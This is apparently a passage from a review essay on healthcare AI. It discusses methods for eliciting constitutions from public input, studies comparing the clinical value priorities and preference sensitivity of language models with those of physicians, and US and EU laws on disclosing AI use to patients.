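In AI development, a constitution is a list of principles that developers use to train a model. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers the principles from people's choices between pairs of replies. Bell and colleagues object that a choice can have many explanations. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both replies ask what this means. The person judging them preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one sounded snarky because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. An LLM given only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

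Their own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses these written reasons, along with general statements about how AI should behave:

1. An LLM rewrites each reason or statement as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. An LLM summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The researchers score the summaries. A principle drawn from reasons scores well if it predicts people's choices, and one drawn from general statements scores well if the statements in its group closely agree. The top five of each kind form the constitution.

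Of 51 people who compared the result with a constitution from the earlier method, 41 preferred it for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set. People probably preferred the new list as a whole because all ten principles from the earlier method concern clear, polite and detailed answers, while the new list also covers harm and bias. A hospital that tests its rules only one by one could miss a gap like this.

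Bell and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions did about equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the version with the new constitution and 37% from the other. The gap of 26 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new constitution includes a principle against giving anyone false or harmful information, and the other contains nothing similar. Any developer could have written that principle without consulting anybody. The experiment therefore shows that a safety principle makes a model safer, but not that elicitation does.

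Bell and colleagues call their lists candidates because the contributors have never seen the principles being scored. They say that the people affected should discuss and ratify a constitution before anyone uses it.

### Where the evidence on safety is missing

None of these projects measured harm to patients. Antoniak and colleagues produced principles, Zhou and colleagues risks and questions, and Hamna and colleagues ratings of answers. Soni and colleagues leave the effect of their criteria on models to future work. Bell and colleagues did measure a model's behaviour, but compared their constitution with a list that did not cover safety.

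A fairer experiment would compare two versions of one chatbot. One would follow a good set of rules written by clinicians and safety engineers, and the other would add the rules that patients had asked for. Researchers would randomly assign users to a version and count missed emergencies, harmful advice and people who gave up seeking care. They would also need to compare costs, because the money for focus groups might prevent more harm if the hospital spent it on auditing replies. Until someone runs such an experiment, a hospital can defend elicitation as fair to patients and as a way of finding problems, but it can't claim that elicitation has made its system safer.

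### Do models share physicians' priorities?

Researchers have also begun to test which values models act on. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Each choice favours some of these four values over others: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once, and twelve models answered each case ten times.

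To infer priorities from the choices, the researchers tagged each option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). For each value *v*, Δ_v is the tag of option 1 minus the tag of option 2. If *p* is the probability of choosing option 1, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

and the weights *w* show how much each value matters to whoever is choosing. One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge promotes autonomy and has no bearing on the other values. The differences are then −2 for autonomy, +1 for beneficence, +1 for nonmaleficence and −1 for justice. With invented weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is −0.6, so this decision-maker would hold the patient about 35% of the time. The researchers finally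 convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6.1% and 12.8% for four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro). The overall priorities of these four were further from the group's than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range. The method matters more than the ranking because all 12 models are now older ones.

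Individual models also gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked, even in cases that divided the physicians. In a typical case the physicians split about 18 to 7, while most models chose the same option in at least nine of ten attempts. But this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of 25 different people, and a single physician asked ten times might be just as consistent. The researchers found no significant difference between how much priorities varied across models and how much they varied across physicians. Their concern about deployment still holds, because if a hospital uses one model, every patient gets advice based on the same priorities, whereas a patient can ask another doctor for a second opinion.

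The tags are a weak point. When eight physicians retagged the cases, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, and with the new tags the full order of the four values stayed the same for just two of the 12 models. The models furthest from the physicians mostly remained so. The finding that a model differs from these physicians is therefore more reliable than its exact ranking of the values. The physicians were also unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and their priorities may differ from those of their patients.

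### Do models act on patients' stated preferences?

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four models change their advice when a patient says what matters to her. It used two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each case had 12 versions with a stated preference, such as putting quality of life before length of life, and one version without a preference, for a total of 104 trials across the four models. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

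Every model acknowledged the patient's preference every time, but their recommendations shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible shift. That maximum is 4 points, so the correct range is about 13% to 27%, which matches the index reported elsewhere in the paper. When the preference implied a direction, the recommendations shifted that way in 62.5% to 100% of cases.

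It is hard to say whether these shifts are too small, because nobody established how far the advice should have moved. The cardiology patient had chest discomfort, and a doctor might rightly recommend the same urgent tests to someone who dislikes treatment. A panel of clinicians could have decided on the right answer for each version. Basu plans such a panel, along with 20 to 30 cases, and calls this study a pilot.

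All four models in the pilot would have passed a check for whether drafts mention the patient's wishes, but that check doesn't measure whether the wishes affect the advice. In one experiment, GPT-5.2's advice was slightly less responsive to the patient's values when the model was instructed to list them before reasoning, though the difference could be chance. A hospital could better test drafted replies by submitting the same question with opposite preferences and having a clinician judge whether the advice differs where it should.

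### Disclosure laws in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI in healthcare. Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had passed no significant legislation on it, while states were acting quickly. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts more than 280 bills this year, of which 33 became law in 22 states. The main disclosure rules are:

| Place | Who must disclose what | Status |
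| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Healthcare providers, when generative AI produces clinical messages to patients | In force |
| Texas | Healthcare providers, when they use AI in care | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots, that the chatbot is AI | In force |
| New York, California, Hawaii | Companies that offer companion chatbots, that the user is talking to AI | In force |
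| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | The same | From 2027 |
| European Union | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, unless the use of AI is obvious | From 2 August 2026, under the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |

The law firm Akerman describes the Texas law as one of the most far-reaching in the country. California's statute, as enacted in 2024, requires disclosure when AI generates clinical communications, but exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. The business news outlet PYMNTS overlooks this exemption when it says that disclosure is required "whenever" AI generates them. The patient with the blood test would have no right to a notice in California, because her doctor checked the draft. The legislature in effect sided with the radiologists who thought that review makes disclosure unnecessary,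 though patients may not agree.

The European rule probably wouldn't help her either. It covers chatbots that patients talk to, whereas she is corresponding with her doctor. The AI Act separately requires AI-written text to be labeled when it is published to inform the public, but that requirement too has an exception for human review.

Other laws go beyond notices. PYMNTS reports that if AI contributes to a decision that harms a patient's care, Colorado requires the hospital to explain the AI's role and offer an appeal. The law's future has been uncertain, and Manatt Health's *Q2 Health AI Tracker* (2026) mentions a court challenge involving the AI company xAI. A December 2025 presidential order also told federal officials to identify state AI laws they consider burdensome. In California, three more laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate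 AI Use in Health Care*. One requires clinics to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when AI informs care, but each clinic has to devise its own controls and measurements.

None of these disclosure laws appears to cite a study of what patients or users expect. The research that Tobey and colleagues mention in the companion laws is clinical. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring such thoughts. Legislators may still have read surveys, since statutes seldom cite them. Manatt's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), a February briefing for health centres in New York, presented a patient survey on consent and disclosure alongside its account of state policy. Surveys therefore reach some people who discuss the rules,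 though this doesn't show that they influenced a law.

Some legislatures have gone further than requiring disclosure. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The 20 regular British users whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed preferred safeguards to a ban, but they can't speak for people whom a chatbot has harmed, so their preference doesn't show that the bans are wrong. Still, several of them had turned to a chatbot because no one else was available, so a state that bans these products should find out where such people go instead.
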